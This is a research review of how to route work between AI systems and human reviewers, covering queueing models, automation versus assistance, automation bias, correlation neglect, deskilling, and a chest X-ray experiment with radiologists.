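The scarcity value of a reviewer's time changes during the day. Each item that joins a queue can delay the ones behind it, and this does more harm when the queue is long. Wang and Rachev conclude that the best policy sends an item to a person only if its risk is above a threshold, and that this threshold should rise with the number of items waiting. In the example with the $100 error, suppose a longer queue raises the scarcity value from $4 to $10. The $12 gain is now less than the total cost of $15, so the item should stay with the AI.

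If the AI becomes less reliable, perhaps because its inputs have changed, leaving items to it becomes riskier, which is a reason to send more of them to people. But future items will also need more review, so reviewers' time becomes more valuable, which is a reason to send fewer. Wang and Rachev advise sending more, but only on the assumption that the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

They also identify a limit that no choice of threshold can overcome. Suppose an AI receives 600 items an hour, and safety rules require a person to review 10% of them normally and 30% when the AI is unreliable. Five reviewers, each handling 20 items an hour, can review 100 an hour. If the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time, they have to review 84 items an hour on average, so they can eventually clear any backlog. If it is unreliable two-fifths of the time, the average is 108 and the backlog keeps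 growing. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, turn away work or relax its safety rules.

### A queue that also supplies the AI's training data

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a social media platform whose reviewers correct the AI's decisions and also supply the labels it learns from. It cites 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

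In their model, the AI can identify a post's type from features such as the words it contains, but cannot tell whether that particular post is harmful. It decides whether to keep the post up for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer should see next. The reviewer always finds out whether the post is harmful and reverses any mistake. Until then, a wrong decision does harm in every period of the post's lifetime (the time during which people still view it).

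Keeping a harmful post and removing a harmless one cause separate losses. Suppose that 70% of posts of one type are harmful and do 3 units of damage per period, while the other 30% provide 2 units of benefit. Keeping all of them loses an average of 2.1 units per post each period, and removing all of them loses 0.6. The AI should therefore remove them, and immediate review would save an average of 0.6 units per post each period. Suppose instead that every post of another type does 0.1 units of damage per period. The average harm is much closer to zero, but the AI can remove all of these posts without making a mistake, so reviewing them saves nothing.

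Platforms typically send a post to review if its estimated harm is between two fixed thresholds. This approach gets the priorities backwards in the example above and doesn't account for the queue. Lykouris and Weng illustrate the second problem with a platform that has one type of post, one new post per period and a reviewer who has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period. With fixed thresholds, the platform sends either all the posts to review or none of them. Sending none leaves the reviewer with nothing to do, while sending all of them makes the queue grow by about one post every two periods, until most posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone reviews them. It would be better to send about half of the posts.

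Their algorithm, called BACID, adds a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the loss per period without review, ℓ is the post's lifetime in periods, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much weight a potential saving gets relative to the length of the queue. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the type with the longest queue, adjusting each queue's length for how quickly people can review that type, and gives the reviewer the oldest post of the chosen type.

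One simulation had two types of post, borderline and usually harmless, both with lifetimes of up to 500 periods. With the longest lifetime and the value of β used in the proof, BACID would admit a borderline post if at most five borderline posts were waiting, and a usually harmless post if at most one of that type was waiting. The number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. BACID's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark in which reviews within capacity happen instantly. Five rules that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted for expected arrivals and staffing, did much worse.

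Congestion also slows learning, because the AI gets a label only when a reviewer reaches the post. A common approach is to assume that reviewing an unfamiliar type of post is as valuable as it could plausibly be, so that these posts join the queue and the AI can learn from them. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail on a platform where half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The AI starts with no data on videos and leaves them up. The videos join the queue, but the queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers never get to them. In a simulation with roughly 38,000 videos, reviewers saw none, and the AI never learned to remove them.

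Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a small priority queue. If the AI can't determine whether a type of post does more harm than good, it puts one post of that type first in line for review. Only one such post can wait at a time. Like the random audits described earlier, this gives the AI labels it would otherwise lack, but it uses reviewers' time only where a label might change how the AI treats a whole type.

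The assumption that reviewers are always right overstates the value of review. If reviewers can be wrong, r would have to be the amount by which a review reduces the loss, which could be small for posts that people also find ambiguous. A post also does the same harm in every period in the model. If most people see a post soon after it appears, a short delay does more harm than it does in the model.

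### Choosing between automation and assistance

Lykouris and Weng's reviewers decide without help from the AI. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, consider how to divide a fixed amount of human time when the AI can also assist. For each item, the AI can decide alone, assist one or more people, or leave the item to people alone. The best choice depends on two kinds of complementarity. Automation is favoured by between-task complementarity, which means that people and the AI do well on different items. Assistance is favoured by within-task complementarity, which means that people tend to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

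Let h be the person's accuracy alone and m the AI's. Let a be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and b the chance that a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. If their errors are independent on items of a given difficulty, the accuracy of an assisted person is

m × [h + a(1 − h)] + (1 − m) × h(1 − b)

For a person who is right 80% of the time, with a at 60% and b at 30%, this gives

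| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 77.6% | Person alone |
| 85% | 80% | 86.6% | Person with AI |
| 90% | 80% | 88.4% | AI alone |

Assistance is the most accurate choice here when the AI's accuracy is between about 67% and 87.5%. This comparison ignores the value of the person's time, which automation would free for other work. Fügener and colleagues include that value and find that the AI should decide more items alone. In one case, the person is up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI, but their time is worth 10 points on another task, so they should never do the original task without the AI.

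They tested the framework in simulations based on an earlier experiment in which people sorted 100 images into ten categories. The AI alone was right on 77 images, and people working without it were right about 68% of the time. The simulated organisation had enough staff for an average of one person per image, but could assign several people to one image and none to another. In the best estimated division, the AI alone handled the 64 images it was most certain about and assisted one person on each of the next 16. Groups of about four people handled each of the remaining 20 without AI.

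This division raised accuracy to about 88%, 19.5 percentage points higher than having one person judge each image alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute a gain of 16.9 points to replacing people with the AI, a gain of 3.0 to giving the freed staff other images, and a loss of 0.4 to assistance. The table shows gains over one unassisted person per image, in percentage points, for the full data and subsets of it.

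| Data | AI decides everything | AI assists on everything | Mixed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI less accurate than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
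| AI more accurate than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

The mixed division and full assistance both use one human judgment per image on average, while full automation uses none. At $2 a judgment, the mixed division costs $200 per 100 images and avoids 10.6 more errors than the AI alone, or about $19 per error avoided. Full assistance costs the same but avoids only 2.8 more, or about $71 per error avoided. When between-task complementarity was low or the AI was much more accurate than people, the mixed division was slightly worse than full automation, despite the added cost of human judgments.

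The data came from online workers in August 2019 and an image-recognition network that is now very old, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of these gains. Fügener and colleagues also seem to have used the same 100 images to estimate accuracy and to test the division of work, which probably makes the results somewhat better than they would be on new images.

Giving the hard images to people worked because people did better on them than the AI. According to the fitted estimates, one person would be expected to beat the AI when its certainty was below about 64%, and a group of five when it was below about 84%. People may have no such advantage over newer models. In the study by Xu and colleagues, a majority vote of people did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini on the items the model was least confident about, so paying more people to judge those items might have gained very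 little.

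## What people do when they see the machine's answer

When people work with an AI's assistance, seeing its answer can change their own, so their errors aren't fixed. Most of the calculations so far assume they are.

In the 1,000-item example, there were 110 items that only the AI got right and 60 that only the person got right. Suppose the person sees the AI's answers and adopts them in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. They gain 77 right answers and lose 42, so their total rises from 850 to 885, still below the AI's 900. Their final answers also repeat 82 of the AI's 100 errors, up from 40, so they have lost most of the difference that made them a useful partner.

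A person who copied the AI every time would only match its 900. To beat it, the person needs what Fügener and colleagues call within-task complementarity. For example, someone who adopted the AI's answer in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong would score 920.

### What experiments have found on average

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with AI usually end up in this middle position. It covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure varied a great deal with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better alone.

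| Experiments | Team compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce open-ended content such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and is consistent with no gain, though it is reliably better than the result for decision tasks.

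One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the choice of benchmark probably explains part of the pattern. The AI raised people's accuracy more on hotel reviews (14 percentage points) than on birds (9), but the team still fell short on hotel reviews because matching the AI there would have taken 18 points.

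In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. These teams beat the better party by 0.22 on average, but with only four comparisons, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about assistance and provides very little about routing.

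The AI in the earlier meta-analysis is also dated, because most of the systems were older classifiers. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The October 2026 version covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

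Teams that divided the labour did better than others in this newer set of studies. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the studies differed in many other ways and the researchers examined many features at once. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. Peer review takes time, so many of the models in these studies are probably well behind today's best. Better models raise the benchmark, and teams could fall further behind it if people keep using advice the same way.

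### How people weigh an AI's answer

To explain why people use advice badly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older economic model of how people change their beliefs. The model uses odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the strength of any new evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is when the answer is yes than when it is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the model can give each source a weight:

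log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(person's own odds)

Someone who reasons correctly sets both weights to 1 and judges the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what they already know. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which is called automation neglect. If b is larger than d, they give it too much, which is called automation bias.

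Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20% and will say yes if the final figure is above 50%. In the table, d stays at 1 and b varies.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Correct (b = 1) | Automation neglect (b = 0.5) | Automation bias (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 30% | 69% |
| 8 | 67% | 41% | 94% |
| 20 | 83% | 53% | 99% |

With automation neglect, the final figure is between the doctor's first view and the correct one, so if the advice changes the doctor's answer, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's answer too. In the middle row, the doctor wastes good advice but does no worse than without it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally when d is 1, so automation neglect alone can't make advice harmful on average. Automation bias can make it harmful, as in the first row, where the doctor says yes although the correct figure is only 43%.

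The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. This automation neglect can't explain why the AI still made some of their judgments worse.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likely cause is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it rests partly on what they have already seen.

Suppose that, before looking at a scan, a doctor gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease. The scan has a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%, and the doctor would say the patient doesn't have the disease. The AI then flags the scan only because of the same shadow. The flag adds no information, so the chance is still 43%. But a doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence triples the odds again to 9:4, or 69%,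 and says the patient has the disease. Among 100 patients like this, about 43 have the disease, so the advice raises the number of errors from about 43 to 57.

Automation neglect can limit the damage. If the doctor weighted the flag at only 0.25, the final figure would be just under 50% and the answer would still be no. Training doctors to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse, unless they also learned to recognise when it was using the same evidence they were.

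Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that is evidence for the disease, because 30% is higher than the average rate. But a doctor who has noticed an obvious shadow might expect the AI to report about 70% if the patient were ill, so 30% is a reason for doubt. A doctor who ignores the connection between the shadow and the AI's estimate becomes more confident that the patient is ill when they should become less confident.

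People may not follow the log-odds model closely, particularly when the AI gives a recommendation without a probability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans for the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. The participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, they moved towards the recommendation by an average of only 7 percentage points.

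The log-odds model predicts that people who start near 50% will change their estimates most. In the experiment, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view, and hardly at all when it agreed with one. On average, those who already put the chance that someone was over 21 at 62% or higher didn't change their estimates when the AI agreed.

Two other models predicted the average answers better. In one, people whose estimate already fits the recommendation keep it, and everyone else moves part of the way to the nearest estimate that fits. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a face belongs to a person over 21, and then reads "More likely Over 21", might move halfway to 50%, ending at 35%. In the example of the shadow, a doctor who behaved like this would move from 43% towards 50% without crossing it, and the double counting would do no harm. The participants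 were members of the public judging faces, so it is unknown whether professionals treat recommendations this way.

### When an AI should assist, replace or stay silent

The damage from correlation neglect depends on how good the AI is and how much of its information the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a person estimating a number. The person and the AI each have some of the many small clues to the right answer, and the information overlap, s, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The person knows how accurate each party is but treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own.

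Let h be the amount of information the person has and a the amount the AI has, in units where whatever is known beforehand counts as 1. The average squared errors are

person alone = 1/(1 + h)

AI alone = 1/(1 + a)

person with AI = 1/T + 2sa/T², where T = 1 + h + a

The first term in the last formula is the error the person would have if the two estimates really were independent. The second is the error added by overlap. In the table, h is 1.

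| AI's information (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, 25% overlap | Person with AI, 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.475 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.408 | 0.480 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.347 | 0.433 |
| 3.0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | – |

(The last cell is empty because an AI with three times the person's information can share at most a third of it with them.)

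At 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call impairment. A somewhat better AI makes the person perform better, which they call augmentation. In the second row, the person with AI also does better than either would alone, which is complementarity. By the third row, the AI does best alone, which they call automation. At 25% overlap, even a weak AI's advice helps, and automation is best only when the AI has more than about 2.6 times the person's information.

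The general rule is that even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of its information. If they have more than half, the AI helps only once

a > (1 + h)(2s − 1)

which is 0.4 in the example with 60% overlap. Above a still higher overlap, 75% when h is 1, the person with AI never beats both parties alone. The best policy is then to use whichever party has more information and not to show the person the AI's answer at all.

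In this model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always benefit from the AI's advice, and the AI alone would never be the best choice. Automation can be the best choice only because people misjudge the overlap. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because the AI draws more clues from the same pool. They conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice unless people get better at using AI.

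This depends on the pool containing enough clues. An AI that sees only X-rays might run out of clues before it reaches the point where it should work alone. The model also leaves out automation neglect, which would reduce both the harm from a weak AI and the benefit from a strong one.

### Less effort

So far, we have assumed that the person gathers the same evidence with or without the AI. But people may examine an item less carefully when they already have an answer in front of them, a response called effort crowd-out. The temptation to do this grows as the AI improves, because errors become harder to find. A person has to check an average of four items to find one error if the AI is right 75% of the time, but 100 if it is right 99% of the time.

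A more accurate AI can make a team less accurate if people check its answers less carefully. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and people correct 60% of its errors without introducing any of their own. The team is right 90% of the time. If the AI is instead right 85% of the time, but people relax and correct only 20% of its errors, the team is right 88% of the time.

Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 job applications. Some received recommendations from a better AI and others from a worse one. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately, spent less time on them and were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically. A fact-checking experiment covered later also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

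Not everyone responds this way, though. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied worked about 4% more slowly when shown AI predictions. Time is only a rough measure of effort, but there is no sign that they were rushing.

Effort also affects who should have the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can let either an employee or an AI decide. An employee whose findings might not affect the decision has less reason to investigate. If the organisation needs that investigation, it may do better to leave the decision with the employee, even though the AI's choices would be closer to what it wants. The organisation may also have reason to invest less in making the AI reliable.

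### Loss of skill

People who rely on an AI for long enough may lose some of the ability that made them worth consulting. Short experiments can't detect this loss, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this effect in Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall.

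The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students who never had it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the harm. Because the students were learning new material, the result applies more directly to trainees than to experienced staff.

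Similarly, if routing gives the AI all the easy items, junior staff may never get the practice they need for the hard ones.

### What people choose to hand over

Some organisations let staff decide which work to give the AI. This is sensible only if people judge the AI separately on each kind of item, but *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) found that they don't.

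The 611 participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. They had a simple rule for one crop and had to learn about the other from experience. For each crop, they could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. In one version of the experiment, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and in others it made systematic errors on one of them.

The AI's performance on one crop was unrelated to its performance on the other, so errors on one shouldn't have affected whether people handed the AI the other. But when the AI made errors on the hard crop, people handed it the easy one less often, although its predictions for the easy crop were still the best possible. When it made errors on the easy crop, people in some cases handed it the hard one more often.

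People can therefore lose too much trust in an AI after seeing its errors, or too little, depending on where they see them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who notices an AI's mistakes on rare illnesses might stop using it for common ones. The AI in the experiment outperformed almost every participant on both crops, even when it made systematic errors, so participants who made a prediction themselves instead of leaving it to the AI usually did worse. A router chosen by the organisation avoids this problem.

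### Repairs

The simplest fix is to ask people for their judgment before they see the AI's. The two judgments can then be combined, which was more accurate than assistance on all 10 datasets in the comparison described at the start, but requires extra human judgments.

Another option is to show people less. In theoretical work cited by Kovach and colleagues, Hoong and Dreyfuss show that a coarse recommendation can be better than a precise probability when people update their beliefs badly. An organisation could also withhold the AI's answer on items where it tends to mislead, though the gain may be small. In the model with 60% overlap, withholding the weakest AI's answers reduces the error only from 0.504 to 0.500. Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, most cases should be decided by either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

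People might also learn to use advice better if they found out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included any such feedback. A typical study lasted one session of about 30 items and never revealed the right answers. The table shows how teams compared with the better party.

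| | With feedback (g) | Without feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations seemed to make no difference in the original meta-analysis, but opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback gives people a way to learn which explanations to believe. The evidence for a benefit is still weak, because the +0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons and is compatible with no gain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Feedback is also hard to provide in fields such as medicine, where the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

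Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, try to change the AI instead. They start from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need help. They train two models, one to agree with people on items where people tend to be confident, and the other to be right on items where people tend to be unsure. For each new item, the system shows the more confident model's answer.

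The experiment used pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for items people find hard | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

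Switching raised the team's accuracy by 6 percentage points over the standard AI. But the teams were simulated using real people's accuracy and confidence and an assumed rule for how disagreement reduces trust, so real people might respond differently. The switching system was right 82.6% of the time on its own, so adding the person lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. A model that has learned to agree with confident people will also sometimes repeat their mistakes, when disagreeing might have made them reconsider.

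## Evidence from radiology on chest X-rays

Much of what researchers know about how professionals use AI advice comes from one experiment on chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, more than earlier studies had, to test whether an AI that was more accurate than most of them would improve their diagnoses. They then worked out who should read each X-ray.

### How the experiment worked

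Radiologists normally read an X-ray with the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI in the experiment, a 2019 Stanford model called CheXpert, uses only the image. Participants saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. This design separates the value of the AI's predictions from the value of information that the AI lacks.

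The X-rays came from 324 past patients in Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists gave the probability that each possible finding was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area that can mean fluid, pus or blood in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem in the heart or the middle of the chest).

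The researchers assigned the X-rays in three ways, because each has a weakness that the others avoid.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

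In the first design, no one reads the same X-ray both with and without the AI. In the second, people do, but they might remember the AI's earlier predictions. They don't seem to have remembered them, because their answers moved towards the AI's only when its prediction was on the screen. The third design rules out such memories but can't distinguish the AI's effect from that of a second look. The AI's effect on accuracy didn't differ significantly between the designs.

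Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read every X-ray with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

### A better AI that did not help

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling X-rays with a finding from those without it. Most radiologists would have agreed more closely with the panel if they had copied the AI's predictions. Seeing those predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate.

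The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The average error was 0.226 when radiologists saw only the X-ray. Adding clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect could be zero, but an improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely.

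Gains and losses of similar size offset each other in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a finding. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved.

Neither distrust nor a lack of effort seems to explain this. The participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

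### The evidence for correlation neglect

In the belief-updating model described earlier, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when both should be 1. This automation neglect alone can't explain the harm.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the model. In one, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and in the other two, they allow for the overlap. The first version fit better, scoring about 3 on a statistic that measures how badly a model fits, while the others scored about 30.

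They also estimated how much each AI prediction should have changed the radiologist's assessment, and how much it would change the assessment of someone who thought it was independent evidence. The table groups the readings by how those two changes compare. Negative numbers mean that error fell.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reasoner |
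|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists improved only in the first group, as correlation neglect predicts. The actual changes in the three groups almost cancel out when weighted by each group's share. An ideal reasoner would have cut the average error by about a third, although some of that gain probably comes from correcting the radiologists' poorly calibrated probabilities.

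The evidence for automation neglect is less secure. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' unassisted probabilities to match how often findings were present, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologists' own. Most of the apparent automation neglect disappeared. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best, though all three fitted much worse than before.

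### Who should read each X-ray

The researchers then used the AI's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction, choosing whichever option had the lowest combined cost of errors and time. They set the cost of a human read at $10, roughly what they had paid per patient, and the cost of an AI read at zero. They set the cost of a false alarm at half that of a missed finding, based on the radiologists' follow-up recommendations. The dollar cost of a missed finding is unknown, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

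For airspace opacity, a radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. The best assignments form a frontier, which gives the lowest possible error total, measured in equivalent missed findings, for each amount of radiologists' time. The frontier runs from having the AI read every X-ray to minimizing errors regardless of the time radiologists spend. Even when only errors matter, the hospital saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, and its error total is lower. Giving every X-ray to a radiologist, with or without the AI, therefore takes more of radiologists' time and results in a higher error total.

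If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At $100, a $10 read by a radiologist is worthwhile only if it prevents the equivalent of at least one missed finding per ten patients, which is possible only where the AI does very badly. If a missed finding costs $1,000, preventing the equivalent of one per hundred patients is enough.

As the cost of a missed finding rises further, the share of X-rays that should go to a radiologist levels off at 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist shouldn't see the AI's prediction. Ideal reasoners, by contrast, should always see the prediction, and at $10,000 per missed finding they should read 79% of the X-rays. The AI should decide the other 21% because an ideal reasoner would reach the same decision.

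Showing actual radiologists the AI's prediction is rarely the best option, because either the AI or the radiologist tends to do better alone. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

### Does one party have to decide alone?

The exercise supports routing cases to either the AI or a radiologist over having the AI assist radiologists, but it didn't test combining their separate predictions. When the researchers combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unassisted probabilities, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.88. A hospital could do something similar by recording the radiologist's assessment before they see the AI's prediction, although radiologists might change what they report if they know a formula will adjust it.

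An AI can also check an X-ray after the radiologist has finished. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that compares each X-ray with the completed report. In about 25 of 25,104 X-rays (0.1%), the system caught a clinically relevant finding that was confirmed to have been missed. Checking afterward keeps the radiologist's first judgment independent of the AI, but it adds the work of reviewing whatever the system flags.

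The exercise is also limited because it considers one finding at a time, while a radiologist's report has to cover them all. The AI did better than 89% of radiologists on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but better than only 42% on edema (fluid in the lungs) and 43% on pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). If even one finding needs a radiologist, the hospital has to pay for the read. Suppose the AI could safely judge each of three findings in half the patients. If those halves were unrelated, only one patient in eight could do without a radiologist. The true share would probably be higher, because a clearly healthy chest is easy to judge on every finding.

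The AI's standing against radiologists also depends on using the panel's verdicts as the standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average view of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The panel might be wrong, but the participants may also share mistakes. If the AI is no better than a typical radiologist, people should read more of the X-rays. The finding that assistance didn't help is more secure, because the change in average error under the alternative standards ranged from a fall of 0.006 to a rise of 0.019.

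*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used CT scans of 920 patients to assess how well a commercial AI and an emergency physician read chest X-rays. CT is more detailed than X-ray, so this standard depends less on opinions about the X-ray itself.

The AI in the experiment is also old. Its developers trained it on about 224,000 X-rays, and it takes images of only 320 by 320 pixels. By comparison, *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, by Erdal, Schueler and colleagues, describes MAIRA-X, a report-writing model developed with 6 million images. A more accurate AI should decide more cases alone, but it wouldn't necessarily be a better assistant, because radiologists could still count the same evidence twice.

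Finally, each participant read only 30 to 120 X-rays with the AI's help, so they had little time to learn when to rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI in their normal work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Disagreements with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, although some radiologists continued to disagree much more than others. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. When a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, both found none in 54% of follow-up scans. The radiologist may still have been right the first time, because treatment could have cleared the blockage.

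### Which radiologists gain

If only some radiologists benefit from an AI's predictions, a hospital could show the predictions only to them. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for differences in benefit among all 227 radiologists, using the 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. An answer counted as right if the radiologist's probability and the panel's average were on the same side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it.

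This half-point gain is weak evidence that assistance helps. For 13 of the 15 findings, the panel judged the finding present in only about 4% of cases, so always answering "absent" would be right about 96% of the time. A small rise in accuracy could therefore come from fewer false alarms, with no improvement in detecting disease. For the same 13 findings, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in how close radiologists' probabilities were to the panel's verdicts.

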